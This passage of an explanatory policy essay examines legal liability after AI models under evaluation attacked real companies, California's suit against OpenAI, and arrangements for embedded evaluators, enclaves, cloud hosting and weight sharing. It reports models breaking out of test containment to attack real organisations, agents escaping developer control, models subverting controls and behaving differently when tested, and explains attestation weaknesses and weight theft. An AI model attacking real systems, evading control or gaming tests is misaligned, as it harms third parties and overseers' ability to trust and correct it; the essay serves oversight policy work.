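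Laws against hacking fit this case poorly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Anthropic's staff intended Claude to attack an invented company on an isolated network. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but the law applies to people and companies, and whether a court would treat a model's reasoning as its operator's intent is unsettled. Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but not over negligently designed software. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The case would be much stronger against staff who saw that a model was attacking a real company and let it continue.

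The victim's best claim is probably negligence, but it isn't very strong. The simplest remedy would be for the developer to promise to compensate victims first and settle with the evaluator afterwards. Developers generally have more money than evaluators, and they choose whom to hire. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it was describing how it would improve its processes and didn't accept legal liability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This would happen if a developer could move its most dangerous tests to a small evaluator and leave the victims to sue a company that can't pay.

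### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI ran both the model and the test environment. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta arguing that OpenAI is responsible because it built the models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them.

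That argument is harder to make about the Irregular incidents. Anthropic built its models, both companies had a part in testing them, and Irregular's network failed to contain them. The evidence of foreseeability is also weaker. OpenAI had several warnings before the main attack, but no earlier warning about Irregular's environment has become public. Foreseeability may be easier to show in future incidents, because developers and evaluators now know what a misconfigured network can lead to.

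California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during tests but had made only 27 public. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

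The claim that OpenAI misled the public would fit an evaluator less well, because an evaluator sells its services to a few developers and usually makes fewer promises to consumers. A public nuisance claim could more easily extend to an evaluator, since California courts can hold a company liable for helping to create a nuisance that someone else controls. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the state is also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with its laws.

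The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be only

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Courts have sometimes counted each misled customer instead. A million customers would bring the total to $5 billion, so the total depends far more on the method of counting than on the number of incidents.

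California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Civil penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of its investigation. The organisations attacked by models from Irregular's environment would also have to bring their own claims, but would first have to work out which company to sue.

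## Other ways to divide access and custody

Developers and evaluators have alternatives to running a test through an API on the evaluator's machines. The evaluator can work in the developer's offices. Both sides can load their secrets into protected hardware that neither can look into. A cloud company can host the model and act as an intermediary. Or the developer can give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and let the evaluator run everything.

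| Arrangement | Who has the model | Who has the tests | Who has the transcripts | Who has the network logs | Who can check deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual API test | Developer | Evaluator, and the developer once a run sends them | Whoever runs the harness; the developer may also have API logs | Evaluator | Each side, for its own copies |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer | Developer, and the evaluator if it brings its own | Developer | Developer | The evaluator, if its access covers the storage systems |
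| Protected hardware | Developer | Evaluator | Nobody in readable form, unless both sides agree otherwise | Whoever operates the machine | Both, by inspecting the program before it runs |
| Cloud-hosted model | Developer and cloud company | Evaluator, and the cloud company while it processes them | Evaluator, and the cloud company if it logs requests | Evaluator, or the cloud company if it also hosts the targets | Each holder, for its own copies |
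| Weights given to the evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |

### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's laptops and offices and have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose its inspector or end the inspection.

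Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Earlier terms gave Anthropic broader powers. It could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October, in which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms in future. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. The two organisations may have settled that assessment's terms before the new ones applied. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It is reasonable to protect such information, but it could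 include far more than customer data and legal advice. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

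### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
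- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internals of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo and Transluce have described what OpenAI can keep out of their reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

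Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

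Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff will start in early December, working on OpenAI's devices and premises, and OpenAI has to approve each staff member. They will see raw reasoning from a handful of models, a large number of past transcripts and some internal tests. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

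OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much wider category than those in Anthropic's October terms. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the model OpenAI withdrew after the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator's results stopped counting as outputs of a "non-public" model once OpenAI released the model. An evaluator could therefore wait for the release, but that doesn't help if OpenAI never releases the model. Transluce's full findings will, however, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

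In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

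Von Arx has the stronger argument about the promise. Slack also matters for custody, because people paste pieces of transcripts into messages, and an assessor who can't search the messages can't find those copies.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of seven principles for assessors. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a past break-in, because the victim needs the time rather than OpenAI.

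### What embedding does to the evidence

Embedding evaluators with the developer keeps the data there. The evaluator doesn't need its own archive of an unreleased model's transcripts, so there are fewer disks, backups and suppliers to worry about. Evaluators still leave with what they remember, which is presumably why OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

An embedded evaluator, however, depends on the developer for nearly all its evidence. The developer provides the laptops, approves access and keeps the records afterwards. It can also mislead the evaluator without meaning to. An embedded evaluator who relied on Anthropic's July list of runs with internet access would have missed the January incident, just as Anthropic did in its first search.

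An embedded evaluator would also have seen only part of the evidence in the Irregular cases, because Irregular held the network logs. METR's incident investigation has the same problem. Embedding works best when the developer also runs the test environment, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) starts its argument for embedding from the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, but the break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why final testing isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so test results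 alone can mislead.

The first two reasons are convincing, and no amount of API access would address them. The third is a weaker argument for embedding on its own, since an evaluator could obtain past transcripts or access to a model's internals without working on site. It does support giving evaluators records of ordinary use, which are much harder to share remotely because they may contain customers' data.

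### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September sets five minimum conditions for embedding:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
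3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms, can speak directly to the company's board, and accept only limited redactions.
4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

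None of the published agreements clearly meets all five conditions. OpenAI has embedded several organisations with different expertise. Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee, but its access falls well short of the fifth condition. Anthropic's METR team comes closer on access. Accenture might not meet the first condition, because it helps businesses deploy AI and some of that work could involve Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A sale would have ended Goodfire's independence from OpenAI.

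Under the exception in the fifth condition, the developer could refuse to let the evaluator see data that a model stole during a test. If the model took 300 customer records from a stranger's database, for example, those records would be sensitive third-party data. But an evaluator asked to confirm their deletion would need to search for them. The developer's software could run the search and show the evaluator only where the matches are.

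### Whether access is enough

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main objection to relying on embedding. An evaluator can read everything on site and still lack a good test for what it wants to find out. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

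Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside verification is valuable but worries that it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If the evaluator's verdict rests on private judgement about private evidence, other researchers can't check it or build standards on it.

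Anthropic responds that it can't publish everything because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. If so, it is better for an outside evaluator to see that information and give reasoned conclusions than for no outsider to see it. METR's November assessment gives this argument some support. Most of its best evidence was redacted, but it still led to calls for new regulation, as NPR reports. However, readers had to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

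The objection is weaker for questions about custody than for questions about a model's intentions. Whether a storage system still contains a particular set of 300 records is a precise question, and there are good ways to test it, so an evaluator mainly lacks access.

### Running the model and the test in protected hardware

Embedding protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because any test the evaluator brings in runs on the developer's machines. Protected hardware is meant to keep both sets of secrets. The model and the test run together in an enclave, the protected area used in confidential computing, which keeps its memory encrypted. Each side needs to know what program is in the enclave before it sends anything, and attestation provides this information:

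1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that will load the model and the tests, run them and release only certain results. Both read its code and compute its hash.
2. The operator starts the program in the enclave. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The hardware computes the hash of the program it has loaded. It signs a statement with that hash, the program's public key and a random number from whoever is asking. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement.
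4. Each side checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the one it computed.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this program can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the tests.
6. The program runs the tests, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Its private key disappears, so any encrypted files left on the machine are unreadable.

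The last step also gives unusually good evidence of deletion. Both sides can check the code to confirm that the program never saves a readable copy, which is much easier than searching for copies later.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (2025), designed for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. They used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. This showed that the idea works, though the model's weights were already public and didn't need protection.

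The hardware itself doesn't seem to slow things down much. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues measured it in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text in protected mode, with a smaller loss for larger workloads. At 8%, a 48-hour job would take

48 / 0.92 ≈ 52 hours.

The cost could be different for a frontier model, which has to run across many chips. Such tools also take staff time. Charnock and colleagues think the tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale, and note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

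The most worrying weakness is physical access to the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that someone with such access could attach a device costing less than $1,000 to the server's memory and, in some cases, extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone holding such a key could produce a valid attestation for an unprotected machine. If the developer owns the machine, the evaluator is relying on the hardware to resist the party best placed to attack it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* had already warned against expecting the protected mode of graphics chips, a young technology, to be flawless.

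The results can also leak secrets. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the program is allowed to release 1 megabyte, a dishonest evaluator could smuggle out at most a millionth of the weights. But 500 tasks of 2,000 characters each also come to about 1 megabyte, so a dishonest developer could get the entire test set in the same output. To protect the tests, the program has to release much less, perhaps only a score for each category.

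That makes an incident hard to investigate. If a model attacked a real company from inside an enclave, neither side could read the transcript. The program could save an encrypted copy under a split key, but that copy would then need to be deleted. An environment with no outside connection avoids much of this problem. Attestation can also cover network settings, so a developer could have confirmed that Irregular's machines were offline without logging in to them.

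### A cloud company in the middle

In a simpler arrangement, a cloud company runs the model on the evaluator's tests without giving the tests to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that runs other companies' models, works roughly like this for ordinary customers. Amazon said in 2025 that developers couldn't see the prompts and answers of customers who used their models on Bedrock.

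The approach needs no new technology, and an evaluator can already use it to test released models. Testing unreleased models is harder because the developer would have to install an unfinished model on another company's service, possibly days before release, and let that company see how heavily the evaluator was using it.

The cloud company becomes a new holder of nearly everything. It has the weights and processes every prompt, and if the evaluator rents its test machines there too, it also has the disks and can record the network traffic. A single break-in or court order could then expose material that two organisations used to keep apart. The obvious candidates are also not neutral, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three build their own models.

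Network logs kept by a cloud company are useful in an investigation because neither the developer nor the evaluator can quietly change them. But a company that only rents out machines has little reason to check the logs for a runaway test, so the contract should give the developer and the evaluator the right to request them after an incident.

The cloud company can confirm that it has deleted its own copies, but it can't confirm what happened to a transcript that the evaluator downloaded. Both sides also have to take the company's word about backups unless it combines the service with attestation.

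### Giving the evaluator the weights

If the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, the developer gets no prompts, answers or test tasks. This completely solves the evaluator's problem and also allows better tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. An evaluator who can see the internals may find dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss.

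The price is a second place from which someone could steal the model. A developer can cancel a stolen API key, but it can't cancel stolen weights. A thief who copied 1 terabyte of weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would need

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The thief could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and use it for as long as it was worth running.

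The developer, rather than the evaluator, would have to worry about deletion. It would have to trust that the evaluator had erased the weights, the backups and any retrained versions, with no better proof than the owner of a stolen database gets. The developer would also have no record of its own if the model broke into a real company, since the evaluator would hold every transcript and network log.

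Encrypting the weights so that they run only in an enclave on the evaluator's machines would help against an ordinary thief, but less against a thief or dishonest employee who could reach the server itself.

For most unreleased models, the better choice is probably what Charnock and colleagues call structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and offers an API that can also return some of the model's internal data or retrain it on request. This brings back the usual problem that the developer receives the tests, but the evaluator gets most of the benefit of having the model without having to guard it. If the developer has already published the weights, a thief would gain nothing by stealing them from the evaluator, so an evaluator with enough computing power has little reason to send its private tests to anyone else's API.
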